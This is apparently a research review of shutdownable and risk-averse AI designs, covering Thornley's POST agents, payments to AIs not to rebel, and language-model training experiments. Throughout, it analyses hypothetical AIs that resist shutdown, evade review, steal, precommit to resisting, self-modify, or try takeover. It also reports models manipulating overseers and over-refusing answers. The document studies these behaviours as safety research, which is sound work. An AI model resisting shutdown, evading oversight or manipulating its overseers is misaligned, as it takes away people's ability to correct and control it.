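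With exact compensation, an override would no longer carry an expected loss, which would meet the challenge. Any error in the compensation brings the incentive back. Nayebi's agent has no incentive to skip asking, but it might prefer to ask people who always say yes. The truthfulness part forbids lying to them but not persuading them with carefully chosen facts. The workshop version also penalizes any action that changes the chance of a shutdown within a set number of steps. Nayebi sets this number to one, so influence that takes more than one step to work might not be penalized.

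Clark's argument doesn't apply to agents that are uncertain about their goals or expect oversight to correct their mistakes. It also doesn't apply to agents with incomplete preferences, which, for some pairs of outcomes, neither prefer one nor value both equally.

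## Can an agent accept shutdown because it has no preference about it?

Compensation for shutdown works only if it exactly balances what the agent would lose. An agent with incomplete preferences doesn't need this balance. If it has no preference between running for one day and running for two, it will still have none when the second day becomes a little more rewarding. The main test here is whether such an agent's acceptance of shutdown is independent of its risk attitude. Figures without a named source are new calculations.

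### Options without a ranking

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, illustrates incomplete preferences with ice cream. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint, and also none between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, even though she prefers mint with chips to plain mint. If she liked pistachio and plain mint exactly equally, adding the chips would make her prefer the mint. Giving each flavor a single score can't represent her preferences, because pistachio would have to score the same as both plain mint and mint with chips, while mint with chips would have to score higher than plain mint.

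Thornley defines preference by behavior. An agent prefers one option to another if it always picks the first, and it lacks a preference between them if it picks at random.

The proposal responds to three theorems in *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024). They show that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so, and that more patient agents will give up more. All three theorems assume complete preferences. An agent with complete preferences is neutral about shutdown only if a short life and a long one are exactly equally good to it, and any small change to either ends that neutrality.

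### Preferences only between lives of the same length

A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, which ends when it shuts down. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. He calls this condition POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". The ice cream customer would choose pistachio if the mint contained something she hated, but a POST agent never forms a preference between trajectories of different lengths, however much better one of them becomes.

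Thornley argues that an agent that picks at random between different lengths of time before shutdown need not resist shutdown half the time, because a competent agent never treats any length as impossible. Resisting might make early shutdown unlikely and allowing it might make early shutdown almost certain, but both leave some chance of each length. The agent is therefore choosing between two gambles over the same set of lengths, and it can prefer one to the other.

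To work out that preference, Thornley adds the condition that an agent with no preference among several outcomes won't give anything up to make some of them more likely. For example, someone who doesn't mind which flavor a prize wheel lands on won't bribe the ice cream seller to bias it. The agent therefore compares actions one length at a time, and takes an action that is better for at least one length and no worse for any other, however likely each length is. Thornley calls this Neutrality.

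His example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips:

| | Paperclips if it shuts down early | Paperclips if it shuts down late | Chance of late shutdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An agent that maximized the average would resist shutdown. A neutral agent would allow it, because resisting would leave it with one fewer paperclip whether it shut down early or late.

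Neutrality gives no answer when one action is better for a short life and another is better for a long one. With some further conditions, including that the agent maximizes expected utility within each length, Thornley derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+. The agent scores an action X by

V(X) = Σₗ uₗ(X given length l)

and picks the action with the highest score. Ordinary expected utility would multiply each term by the chance of that length, which X may affect, but this rule leaves the chances out. The agent acts like a person who is certain that nothing she does can change her chance of dying at any moment. She would still make long-term investments, but she wouldn't pay for protection. A designer can give some lengths more weight than others by training the agent on suitable choices.

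The argument works only if resisting shutdown sets the agent back in some way. Thornley thinks it nearly always will, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could use for its goals. One exception is an agent that builds its paperclip factory on top of the only shutdown button because that happens to be the most convenient site. Such accidents would be unlikely to matter if there were several ways to shut the agent down.

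### Changing the agent's risk attitude

POST allows almost any ranking of same-length outcomes, so the agent can be cautious or bold about paperclips. In the table, allowing shutdown gives it one extra paperclip at either length. An agent that respects dominance will therefore allow shutdown at every α, so its acceptance of shutdown is risk-invariant in this case. This also holds for an agent that applies Buchak's rule within each length, since Neutrality, unlike Neutrality+, doesn't require expected utility.

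Risk attitude can matter when resisting shutdown also changes how uncertain the payoffs are. Suppose an assistant invests money for Alice. However long it runs, its strategy has an even chance of earning 100 or nothing. It could move to a server that Alice can't reach, where it would earn a sure 40. A risk-neutral assistant stays, because its strategy is worth 50. At α = 0.01, the strategy is worth 38, so the assistant moves. It moves to get the sure income, not to escape shutdown. If it could get the same income where it is and save the cost of moving, it would stay at every α.

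Greater risk aversion can also stop an agent from resisting. Thornley considers an agent that would take its survival as evidence of power, so if it resisted and survived, it would expect to make 10 paperclips in the second period instead of 2. Allowing shutdown then scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 10 = 10, so a risk-neutral agent resists. If the designer applies the same CARA curve to both lengths, the agent allows shutdown once α exceeds about 0.37. Thornley expects such cases to be rare, partly because surviving with little effort would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put few resources into resisting.

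The agent's neutrality also makes it reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an assistant can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and it earns another $100 if it is still running in the next period. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works and a 1% chance if it steals. Working therefore earns $100 on average and stealing only $3, but a neutral assistant steals because stealing earns an extra dollar whether or not it is shut down. Raising α doesn't help, because the extra dollar is certain. Thornley replies that the user can shut the assistant down and retrain it to care about breaking the law, since it won't resist.

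Risk attitude still affects how the agent handles other dangers. Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, so being hit by a car doesn't count as shutdown. In one of his examples, a robot can either wait and earn 3 for certain or cross a busy road with an even chance of earning 4 or nothing. It waits unless it is very risk-seeking, with α below about −0.61.

### Deciding before the news arrives

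A neutral agent may also want to decide before it learns something. In an example Thornley adapts from Soares and colleagues, an assistant earns its user $1 on each of two days. If a coin then lands heads, the assistant runs for a third day and earns nothing. If it lands tails, there is a 20% chance that the assistant runs for a third day and earns $3, and otherwise it shuts down after two days. Before the toss, the assistant can build a robot that will resist shutdown if the coin lands tails, raising the chance of a third day in that case from 20% to 80%.

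| | Average earnings if it runs for two days | Average earnings if it runs for three days |
|---|---|---|
| No robot | $2 | $2.50 |
| Free robot | $2 | $3.33 |

The robot makes three-day lives more likely to be profitable, so the assistant builds it. Under Neutrality+ with equal weights, a risk-neutral assistant would pay up to about $0.42 for the robot. That maximum falls to $0.25 at α = 0.5 per dollar and $0.15 at α = 1.

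Suppose the robot costs $0.30 and the assistant could wait for the toss before deciding. After tails, the robot would cost $0.30 at either length and bring no benefit at a given length, so the assistant wouldn't build it. After heads, the assistant would have no use for a robot. Waiting therefore means going without the robot, and a risk-neutral assistant would pay up to $0.12 to decide before the toss. An agent that readily accepts shutdown can refuse free information even though it is risk-neutral within each length. Thornley shows that neutral agents violate the independence axiom, which is the cause Wakker identified. At α = 0.5, the robot isn't worth $0.30, so the assistant doesn't mind waiting.

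Thornley doubts that this will cause much trouble in practice. Setting up such a commitment takes resources, and a neutral agent would choose the way that uses the fewest resources. It would therefore probably not try to hide what it was doing, so people could notice and shut it down.

### Training agents to be neutral

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained agents to choose randomly between lengths by using a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same length. Their agents were simple and learned to move around a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested the method on larger agents and on grids the agents had not seen in training.

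The agent moves around a grid of up to five by five cells and collects coins of different values. It shuts down after a fixed number of moves unless it steps on a button that delays this. Each agent plays the same grid 32 times in a row without remembering its earlier runs. The reward for a coin of value c is

r = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where i is the number of the current run, a is how many earlier runs had the length it has now chosen, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect at the chosen length. The constant λ is below 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose the long run first has its second reward multiplied by about 0.95 if it chooses the long run again and 1.05 if it switches. Because it can't remember what it did, it can't alternate on purpose, and the best it can do is choose at random.

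Cullen and colleagues measured usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, which for two lengths ranges from 0 if the agent always chooses the same one to 1 if it chooses each equally often. They trained agents on 976 grids with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on 200 others. They also trained a language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 multiple-choice descriptions of similar situations and tested it on 1,000 more. For comparison, they trained other agents with an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins.

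| | Usefulness, ordinary reward | Usefulness, new reward | Neutrality, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid agent, PPO | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| Grid agent, A2C | 0.635 | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.966 |

With the ordinary reward, neutrality was zero in every case. A neutrality of 0.75 means choosing one of the two lengths about 79% of the time, so the grid agents were some way from an even split. The grid agents trained with the new reward were also more useful on unfamiliar grids, perhaps because choosing at random kept them from memorizing the training grids.

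Another test came closer to real resistance. In 100 prompts, Llama could either influence a human overseer, which raised its expected reward but reduced oversight, or leave oversight in place and do better for its chosen length. The model trained with the ordinary reward influenced the overseer 91% of the time, compared with 47% for the one trained with the new reward. The drop is large, but Neutrality implies that the figure should be zero. A rate near one half may mean that the model had learned to choose at random rather than to avoid accepting a worse result in exchange for a longer life.

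Cullen and colleagues plan to test whether agents trained this way follow Neutrality+ when outcomes are uncertain. The coins in their grids have known values, so the results don't show what would happen if a designer changed the agent's risk attitude. In a later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the team applied the reward to two larger language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

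### Accepting shutdown without asking first

An agent that never resists shutdown may still act before anyone has a chance to object. Rob could book a hotel without asking Alice and then shut down as soon as she told it to. Thornley's aim is also narrower than corrigibility, which includes accepting modification and repairing safety measures.

POST can even make Rob less willing to ask. In the original off-switch game, Alice's "no" switches Rob off. Take the example in which the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to her and she always answers correctly, and suppose there is a slight chance that she will switch Rob off for some unrelated reason if it books at once. Neutrality+ with equal weights then gives these scores:

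| | Worth if Alice switches Rob off | Worth if Rob keeps running | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book at once | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Ask | 0 | 45 | 45 |

Rob books without asking. It acts as if it couldn't affect the chance of being switched off, and booking first secures the room whether or not it is switched off. The dominance argument for asking fails because it relied on Rob preferring a vetoed booking to a bad one. Here Rob is switched off earlier if the booking is vetoed than if it is bad, so Rob has no preference between them.

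Rob's decision to ask now depends on its risk attitude, and it asks only if α is above about 0.26. A designer could also make a risk-neutral Rob ask, without changing its risk attitude, by giving the shorter life less than an eighth of the weight of the longer one. A better solution may be to separate the veto from the off switch. If a "no" cancels the booking but leaves Rob running, asking no longer affects how long Rob runs, and Rob asks at every α as before.

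### When a missing preference leads to waiting

A POST agent chooses at random when it has no preference, but in other theories the agent waits. The economist Truman Bewley described agents that consider a range of probabilities and prefer one option to another only if it is better on average under all of them. He also assumed inertia, meaning that such an agent keeps to the status quo unless it prefers something else. In the economist Georgios Gerasimou's theory of choice deferral, an agent may put off choosing when no option is at least as good as all the others.

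Suppose a booking is worth either 60 or −40 to Alice, and Rob knows only that the chance of the good outcome is between 35% and 65%. For a risk-neutral Rob, the expected value of booking is between −5 and 25, so Rob has no preference between booking and not booking. Under Bewley's rule, Rob neither makes a new booking nor cancels an existing one. If Rob delays the choice instead, it could use the time to ask Alice.

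This kind of waiting is not risk-invariant, because Rob lacks a preference only when α is between about −0.004 and 0.021. Rob books if it is more risk-seeking than that and decides not to book if it is more risk-averse. But the designer can choose what Rob does when it has no preference (pick at random, keep the status quo, or ask) without changing α. Thornley notes that keeping the status quo doesn't always work, because some choices have no obvious status quo.

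Benavoli and colleagues treat the off-switch problem as a signalling game, in which the AI learns about the human's preferences from her messages. They extend the game to humans who cannot rank some of their options because they find them incomparable. An AI facing such a human may be unable to rank deferring against acting.

Suppose a hotel scores 30 for comfort and −10 for Alice's budget, compared with no booking. She can't decide whether to book it, so Rob puts even odds on her saying yes. Asking annoys her, which takes 2 off both scores.

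| | Comfort | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Book | 30 | −10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, at a charge of 2 | 13 | −7 |

Asking is better than booking for her budget and better than doing nothing for her comfort, so Rob can't rank it against either. If Rob follows a rule of asking whenever it can't rank the options, it will therefore ask at any charge below 5. In the earlier hotel example, even a small charge broke the exact ties that such a rule relies on. If Rob applies the CARA formula to each score, the rule works at a charge of 2 for any α from zero up to about 0.33, so Rob's deferral is risk-invariant over a fairly wide range even though asking isn't free.

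### Can someone exploit the gaps?

The usual objection to incomplete preferences is that they leave an agent open to exploitation. Someone holding mint ice cream with chocolate chips might swap it for pistachio, and then swap the pistachio for plain mint. She had no preference against either swap, but she ends up with something worse than what she had at the start. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. An AI that foresaw this danger might complete its own preferences, and could then start to resist shutdown.

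Thornley replies that the agent can avoid the loss through resolute choice. If it plans not to end up with plain mint and keeps to the plan, nobody can exploit it, and it has no reason to change its preferences. Thornley argues that designers need only know that an agent can behave this way, whether or not resolute choice is rational. The gaps should also rarely arise in practice, because under Neutrality+ the agent has complete preferences over gambles that share the same possible lengths, and Thornley argues that a competent agent faces only such gambles.

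The agent still violates independence, which makes it vulnerable to other money pumps. Thornley accepts that this might lead an agent to modify itself. He expects self-modification to be difficult and to take a lot of resources, and thinks a neutral agent would use the method that takes the fewest, which people would probably notice.

Resolute choice may also weaken Thornley's answer to the coin example. He argues that an agent unable to commit itself in advance won't resist shutdown once it has seen the coin. But an agent that keeps to its plans can commit itself without building a robot. It could plan to spend $0.30 on resisting if the coin lands tails, which scores 4.90 under Neutrality+ compared with 4.50 for never resisting, and then carry out the plan. A designer would need an agent that keeps to its plan when refusing bad swaps but is willing to abandon a plan for resisting shutdown.

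## Does making an AI risk-averse make it defer, and can the two be trained separately?

Making an AI more risk-averse can lead it to accept human control in one situation and evade it in another, depending on which is the riskier option. Raising α while holding everything else fixed tests whether deferral is risk-invariant. Experiments on language models bear on the other sense of independence, whether developers can train deferral without changing the risk attitude. Figures without a named source are new calculations.

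### Paying an AI to cooperate

An AI with no preference about how long it runs needs no payment to accept shutdown. As a fallback for AIs that do care how long they run, Thornley and his fellow philosopher William MacAskill propose in *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026) making AIs risk-averse about the resources they control, such as money and computing power. People could then pay an AI with the wrong goals not to rebel.

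Suppose an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the world, and that it will end up with nothing if it fails. If it is risk-neutral, people would have to offer it more than half of the universe's resources to keep it from trying. If it has CARA utility with α = 0.01 per dollar, $394 is enough, even if it sees only a 51% chance that people will keep their promise.

The price is low because CARA utility never rises above 1, however much the AI gains. A 50% chance of everything is therefore worth at most 0.5. A 51% chance of x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)), which passes 0.5 when x is about 393.2. If p is the chance of payment and q the chance that a rebellion succeeds, the AI cooperates when

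x > (1/α) × ln[p / (p − q)]

A payment of $82 would be enough if the AI were 90% sure of receiving it, but no sum would be certain to work if the AI thought payment was no more likely than a successful rebellion.

Thornley and MacAskill say the $394 is equivalent to about 10 cents a day for an AI that discounts future payments by 10% a year. With an α of 0.000001, the price rises to about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which they think could still be worth paying for a very capable AI.

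They also warn against making α too large. An AI that is too cautious may prefer a small theft that will almost certainly succeed to a larger payment that may never arrive. The table gives certainty equivalents in dollars for their example:

| α | Cooperate: 51% chance of $394 | Rebel: 50% chance of everything | Steal: 99% chance of $10 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 182 | 693 | 9.9 | Rebels |
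| 0.01 | 69.33 | 69.31 | 9.9 | Cooperates |
| 0.05 | 14.3 | 13.9 | 9.9 | Cooperates |
| 0.1 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 9.8 | Steals |

At these odds and this payment, the AI cooperates only when α is between about 0.01 and 0.072. A higher payment would lower the bottom of this range but hardly change the top, because an AI at the top is so cautious that it gains almost nothing from extra money.

Thornley and MacAskill prefer CARA to other kinds of risk aversion partly because a CARA agent doesn't become bolder as it gets richer. Trainers can also check its choices without knowing how much it already has. Unlike Buchak's rule, CARA satisfies the independence axiom, so it doesn't by itself give an agent a reason to turn down free information.

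### Why cooperation isn't deference

The AI in this example compares a likely payment with a slightly less likely prize and takes the payment, without consulting anyone. It rebels if the payments stop or if it becomes sure that it would win. It hasn't ceded the choice to a human, because an agent that had would abide by the human's verdict even when it expected to gain more by rebelling.

People could still pay the AI to defer. Thornley and MacAskill suggest that an AI could earn its wage as long as it follows instructions and isn't caught doing anything suspicious. Those instructions could include asking before any irreversible step. The AI would then ask because the deal required it, and α would determine how much people had to pay.

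The payment can be very small. In one of their examples, a task would lower the AI's chance of a successful rebellion from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe in return, while an AI with α = 0.01 would want $1.99. By the same reasoning, an AI with α = 0.01 would accept an off switch that lowered the chance from 50% to 40% for about $18, and an AI with α = 0.001 would want about $182. This kind of deferral is separately adjustable, because people can change the payment without changing α, but it isn't risk-invariant, because $18 is enough at α = 0.01 and too little at α = 0.001.

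### Which option is the gamble?

The deal works because rebellion is riskier than cooperation, but in other situations accepting oversight is the riskier choice. Suppose an AI has built up resources worth 100 to it on a project. If it submits the project for review, it has an even chance of keeping all 100 or losing everything. If it evades the review, it keeps 40 for certain. A risk-neutral AI submits, because submitting is worth 50 to it. With α = 0.02, submitting is worth only 28.3, so the AI evades. The AI switches from submitting to evading at an α of about 0.008.

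Swapping the payoffs reverses the result:

| | Submit | Evade | Risk-neutral AI | AI with α = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review is the gamble | 100 or 0 | 40 for certain | Submits | Evades |
| Evasion is the gamble | 40 for certain | 100 or 0 | Evades | Submits |

Raising α to make the AI safer would work in the second case but do harm in the first. A developer could also change the payoffs. If she guaranteed the AI 40 even when the reviewer rejects the project, submitting would be at least as good as evading, no matter what the reviewer decided. The dominance argument from the off-switch game would then apply, and the AI would have no reason to evade at any α.

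Greater risk aversion can also make an AI less obedient, because following an instruction can be a gamble. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that cares only about human welfare and is highly risk-averse about it. Its user tells it to do something that will almost certainly help people a great deal but slightly raises the chance of a terrible future. The user thinks the risk is worth taking, but the AI may refuse, or do something more drastic to prevent the terrible future.

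Payment reduces this problem, because the AI can use the money to make a catastrophe slightly less bad, and a very risk-averse agent values that highly. Suppose the AI is 50% sure that it would receive and spend its payment even if a catastrophe happened. It will then follow instructions that it thinks roughly double the chance of catastrophe. If it is 90% sure, it will accept a tenfold increase. It would have to be more than 99.9% sure to accept a thousandfold increase, such as from one in a million to one in a thousand. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining CARA with a goal of maximizing welfare without constraints, and favor goals built around following instructions.

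### Caution that comes from the situation

An agent can behave cautiously or recklessly without any change in its α. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents that have to stop when a budget runs out. In their example, the budget is a user's goodwill. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give a very detailed one:

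| | Possible effects on goodwill | Average | Average if only 10 is left to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best on average. But if the user has only 10 units of goodwill left and this is the last round, the assistant can't lose more than 10, because the user will leave once they are gone. It therefore ignores most of the possible damage and gives the detailed answer. The user bears the rest of the loss, as creditors do when a company with limited liability fails.

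A longer conversation has the opposite effect, because the assistant gains nothing more once the user has left, and asking for detail is the only action that never drives her away. If enough rounds remain, the assistant will start by asking, to build up goodwill before it risks an answer. The designer hasn't changed α or the rewards in either case. The number of remaining rounds and the limit on losses are enough to change whether the assistant asks, so an observer who saw it asking more often couldn't conclude that it had become more risk-averse.

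### One setting for caution and handing over

Some designs tie deferral to caution on purpose. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, describes an idealized agent that considers a set of possible models of the world and judges each plan by the model in which that plan does worst. One parameter sets how many models the agent considers, and so how pessimistic it is. At each step, the agent can act for itself or hand control to a mentor, who may be a human.

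A simplified version of the hotel example shows how the parameter affects both kinds of choice. A booking is worth either 60 or −40 to Alice, and Rob's best estimate is a 65% chance that she wants it. Rob values letting Alice choose at 10, and judges the booking by the lowest probability it considers possible:

| Chances Rob considers | Worst-case value of booking | If Alice can choose | If Rob must decide alone |
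|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70% | 20 | Books | Books |
| 45–85% | 5 | Hands over | Books |
| 35–95% | −5 | Hands over | Does nothing |

Rob is risk-neutral in every row, so its deferral changes while α stays fixed. In that sense, deferral can be adjusted separately from risk attitude. But the same parameter also affects Rob's willingness to act alone when it doesn't know the odds, so the designer can't make Rob hand over more often without also making it more averse to ambiguity.

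Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, avoid causing any kind of event that has never happened before, without anyone having to define which events are bad. The agent also eventually performs at least as well as its mentor. It defers to the mentor less often as it learns, so its deference reflects what it doesn't yet know rather than a lasting commitment to obey. They don't offer a practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind, and the agent can run only when its set of models is very simple.

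### Objections to risk-averse AIs

The simplest of several objections to paying risk-averse AIs is that it stops working once an AI is almost certain to succeed if it rebels. For example, a certain payment of $800 gives an AI with α = 0.01 a utility of 0.9997, so it would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97%. Thornley and MacAskill accept this objection, and hope that earlier, weaker AIs will have helped people align the stronger ones by then.

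One critic replies that cautious AIs might take deals, or do nothing, until they reach that point. Bolder AIs might attempt a takeover too early and fail, which would be a much clearer warning than a confession that an AI was paid to make in a laboratory. The counterargument is that even a bold AI wouldn't try without some real chance of success, so waiting for a warning means accepting that chance. People could also test a risk-averse AI by giving it $100 and telling it to donate the money to a particular charity. An AI with other goals would spend the money on something else, and anyone with access to the AI could repeat the test. The critic still expects a failed takeover to convince more people.

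Another objection is that if an AI cares so much about not losing what it has, anyone who can take that away, including its developers, can control the AI with threats. The critic compares this to making a scientist work for you by holding something precious to her. She would look for a way to take it back and escape. The AI might do the same, because the risk of a mistake by the developers over many years might seem worse to it than the one-time risk of getting caught. The reply is that an AI with α = 0.01 cares mostly about its next $400 or so, which it will earn in 40 days at $10 a day. The developers are much less likely to make a mistake in that time than an escape is to fail.

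The reply about threats from outsiders is similar. An offer or threat from a stranger might be a test by the developers, and a stranger can't see clearly whether the AI has complied. Developers can watch the AI closely and build a record of keeping their promises. Since a risk-averse AI gives more weight to an offer's credibility than to its size, a stranger can't make up for a lack of trust by promising more. This affects whom the AI obeys, but it depends on the developers' offer actually being more credible.

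An AI may have to submit work that nobody can check, such as a plan for making the next AI safe. If people pay only when they like the plan, the AI has a reason to tell them what they want to hear. Thornley and MacAskill propose paying a wage for following instructions, whatever people think of the plan, and adding a bonus years later if the plan turns out to be good. Delaying the $394 by five years raises it to about $633. The bonus gives the AI a reason to be honest only if it expects that people will eventually be able to recognize good work.

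Others worry that a risk-averse AI would be too timid to be useful. Thornley and MacAskill distinguish the AI's attitude to its own money from its attitude to the user's. Most hedge fund traders are cautious with their own money, but their bonuses encourage them to take risks with the fund's. An AI could similarly be cautious with its wages and bold with its user's investments.

The distinction also matters for whether Rob asks Alice before booking. If Rob's pay rises and falls with how much Alice likes the hotel, Rob's attitude to risking its own money affects whether it asks her. If Rob instead gets a fixed fee for asking before every booking, and loses the fee if it skips a question, asking is at least as good for Rob as not asking, whatever the value of α. This assumes that Rob cares only about the fee and that someone can check whether it asked.

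### Does training at low stakes carry over?

The hardest objection to settle is that caution learned from small gambles may not carry over to enormous ones. Developers can train an AI with a real choice between $4 and an even chance of $10, but they can't safely offer it a real chance to take over the world.

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues, including Thornley, tested this on hypothetical gambles. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, using α = 0.01 to determine the right answers. They then had it choose between a safe option, which stood for cooperating with humans, and a small chance of an astronomical prize, which stood for rebelling.

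| Training on low stakes | How often the model chose the safe option at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| None | About 2% |
| Imitating worked answers | 70% |
| The same, with some questions where options tie | 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Adding a "risk aversion" signal to the model's internal activity | 39% |

The team found similar results for smaller and larger Qwen models and for models from the Gemma and Llama families. Some of the caution also carried over to gambles with computing time, human lives and a user's money. But even the best versions of Qwen3-8B took the long shot in about a third of cases, which Zhang and colleagues say is too often for risk aversion to be a dependable safeguard.

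Dhoot and colleagues tried a different kind of training on four newer models, two Qwen and two Gemma. They wrote a short first-person description of a risk-averse character who values modest, reliable pay over long shots. One copy of each model had this description in its instructions and acted as teacher. Another copy, without the description, learned to respond as the teacher would in open-ended situations involving topics such as personal finance and charity grants. The training did not include the two-option menus with stated probabilities that make up the main test.

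In one item from that test, a model with $70,000 in the bank chooses between two gambles. The first has an 86% chance of winning $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing everything. The second has a 78% chance of winning $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing everything. The second is worth far more on average, $678,800 compared with $14,280. An agent with α = 0.01 picks the first, because at these stakes its choice depends almost entirely on the chance of losing everything.

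The character training worked unevenly. On the standard test, it did about as well as training directly on menus of gambles. Dhoot and colleagues then changed the format, for example by having the model act through a software tool or describing the odds in words. The best character-trained versions of the two Qwen models chose as a CARA agent would in 90% and 95% of these cases, compared with 46–57% for the models trained on menus. For the Gemma models, training on menus worked at least as well as character training. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down favorable gambles in every test near the point of indifference.

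Dhoot and colleagues also looked for side effects of the training. All four models showed a stronger preference for rewards that come sooner. A model with that preference might be less willing to wait for an answer before acting, which would disappoint a designer who hoped that caution would make it more patient. The study also asked the models about survival, power and wealth, and tested how readily they leave unpleasant conversations. The changes on these measures were less consistent across models. The survival questions give some evidence of a model's attitude to shutdown, but they don't test whether it would ask before acting or accept a veto.

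### How cautious are current models?

Models that haven't had this training also become more cautious as the stakes rise, though much less than a CARA agent would. Mikaelson and colleagues varied the average value of a gamble from $10 to $10 million and measured the risk premium, the share of that average that a model gives up to avoid the gamble. For Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the premium rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to roughly 15% at the highest. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at the lowest stakes and had a premium of about 8% at the highest. Two open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes.

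Thornley and MacAskill use an α of 0.01 as their example, which corresponds to a premium of 5% on an even chance of $20 or nothing. But an agent with that α would sell an even chance of $20 million or nothing for about $69, a premium of more than 99.99%. With a premium of 15%, the same gamble would still be worth $8.5 million, so at high stakes these models are not nearly cautious enough to prefer a small payment to a large gamble.

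Mikaelson and colleagues suspect the models may be imitating people, who also become more cautious as stakes grow. They point out that a fund manager might test a model with a small sum and then give it the whole portfolio, wrongly expecting the same behavior. A user could make the same mistake with deferral by assuming that an assistant will ask before buying a house as often as it asks before making a $50 purchase.

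### When do models ask, abstain or stop?

Refusing to answer is one kind of deferral that is easy to measure. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) gave six language models from three families questions that they could answer or refuse. The prompt stated the score for a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal. Including these scores improved the models' results when the penalty for a wrong answer was large, but not when it was small, because the models still refused some questions they should have guessed on.

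One of the low-penalty settings gave four points for a right answer and took away one for a wrong one. On a question with four possible answers, a random guess is then worth 0.25 points on average. An agent with α above about 0.12 per point would still prefer to refuse, so risk aversion could explain a refusal there. But the models also refused when a right answer gained one point and a wrong one lost none. A guess can't score lower than a refusal in that case, so an agent that respects dominance and cares only about the score has no reason to refuse, however risk-averse it is.

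These refusals must therefore have some other cause. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* suggests that models struggle to combine the skills the task requires. They may also have learned to refuse as a habit. Either way, a model's refusal rate is a poor measure of its risk attitude, and changing one may not change the other in the way theory predicts.

A designer might give an agent that carries out long tasks a rule such as "ask whenever you are less than 90% sure". The threshold can be set without changing α, but how well the rule works depends on the accuracy of the agent's confidence estimates. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for producing such estimates and tests some of them on four models over tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current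 step number. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later steps.

They also show that accurate confidence in each step doesn't give accurate confidence in the whole task. For example, an agent might be right to be 95% confident in each of ten steps. It would complete all ten correctly only about 60% of the time if the errors are independent, but 95% of the time if they always occur together. Under the 90% rule, the agent would not ask in either case, because its confidence in each step is above the threshold.

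Lin and colleagues argue that a designer needs to know whether stepping in now would change the outcome, which is different from how likely the task is to fail. This is close to the value of learning first. A task may be very likely to fail for reasons that no answer from the user could fix, so asking her would only take up her time.

### Training both in the same model

None of these experiments changes a language model's risk attitude and then counts how often it asks, hands over a decision or stops, and none trains asking and risk attitude as separate targets in one model. Other researchers or AI companies may have done so. Dhoot and colleagues come closest in their training, since they changed risk attitudes and then tested related traits. The test battery by Romero, Li and colleagues also measures something close, but not how readily a model lets a human decide.

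*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one model whose risk aversion a user can adjust while it is running. Earlier methods fixed the level during training, so each level needed its own model. The risk here is of a poor or harmful response, not of losing money. A researcher could still use such a model to test whether increasing its risk aversion, with everything else unchanged, makes it ask more questions.

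Thornley and MacAskill describe another training method that could, on paper, keep the two apart. In reinforcement learning, an AI gets a numerical reward for what it does. They propose also paying the AI real money at each step, with the amount set by the reward. Leaving out discounting, an AI that already has A dollars and earns a reward of r receives

P = (1/α) × ln[1 / (1 − βr × exp(αA))]

where β sets the overall scale. This payment raises the AI's CARA utility by exactly βr. The behavior that earns the highest average reward therefore also gives the highest expected utility from money, at whatever α the developer has chosen. They call the method payment-augmented reinforcement learning, and intend it to train risk aversion and capability at the same time.

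Asking could be part of what the reward covers. Suppose asking the user earns a reward of 0.6, while acting alone has an even chance of earning 1 or 0. The AI starts with no money and β is 0.5:

| α | Payment for asking | Payment for acting alone | Certainty equivalent of acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $35.67 | $69.31 or nothing | $28.77 |
| 0.05 | $7.13 | $13.86 or nothing | $5.75 |

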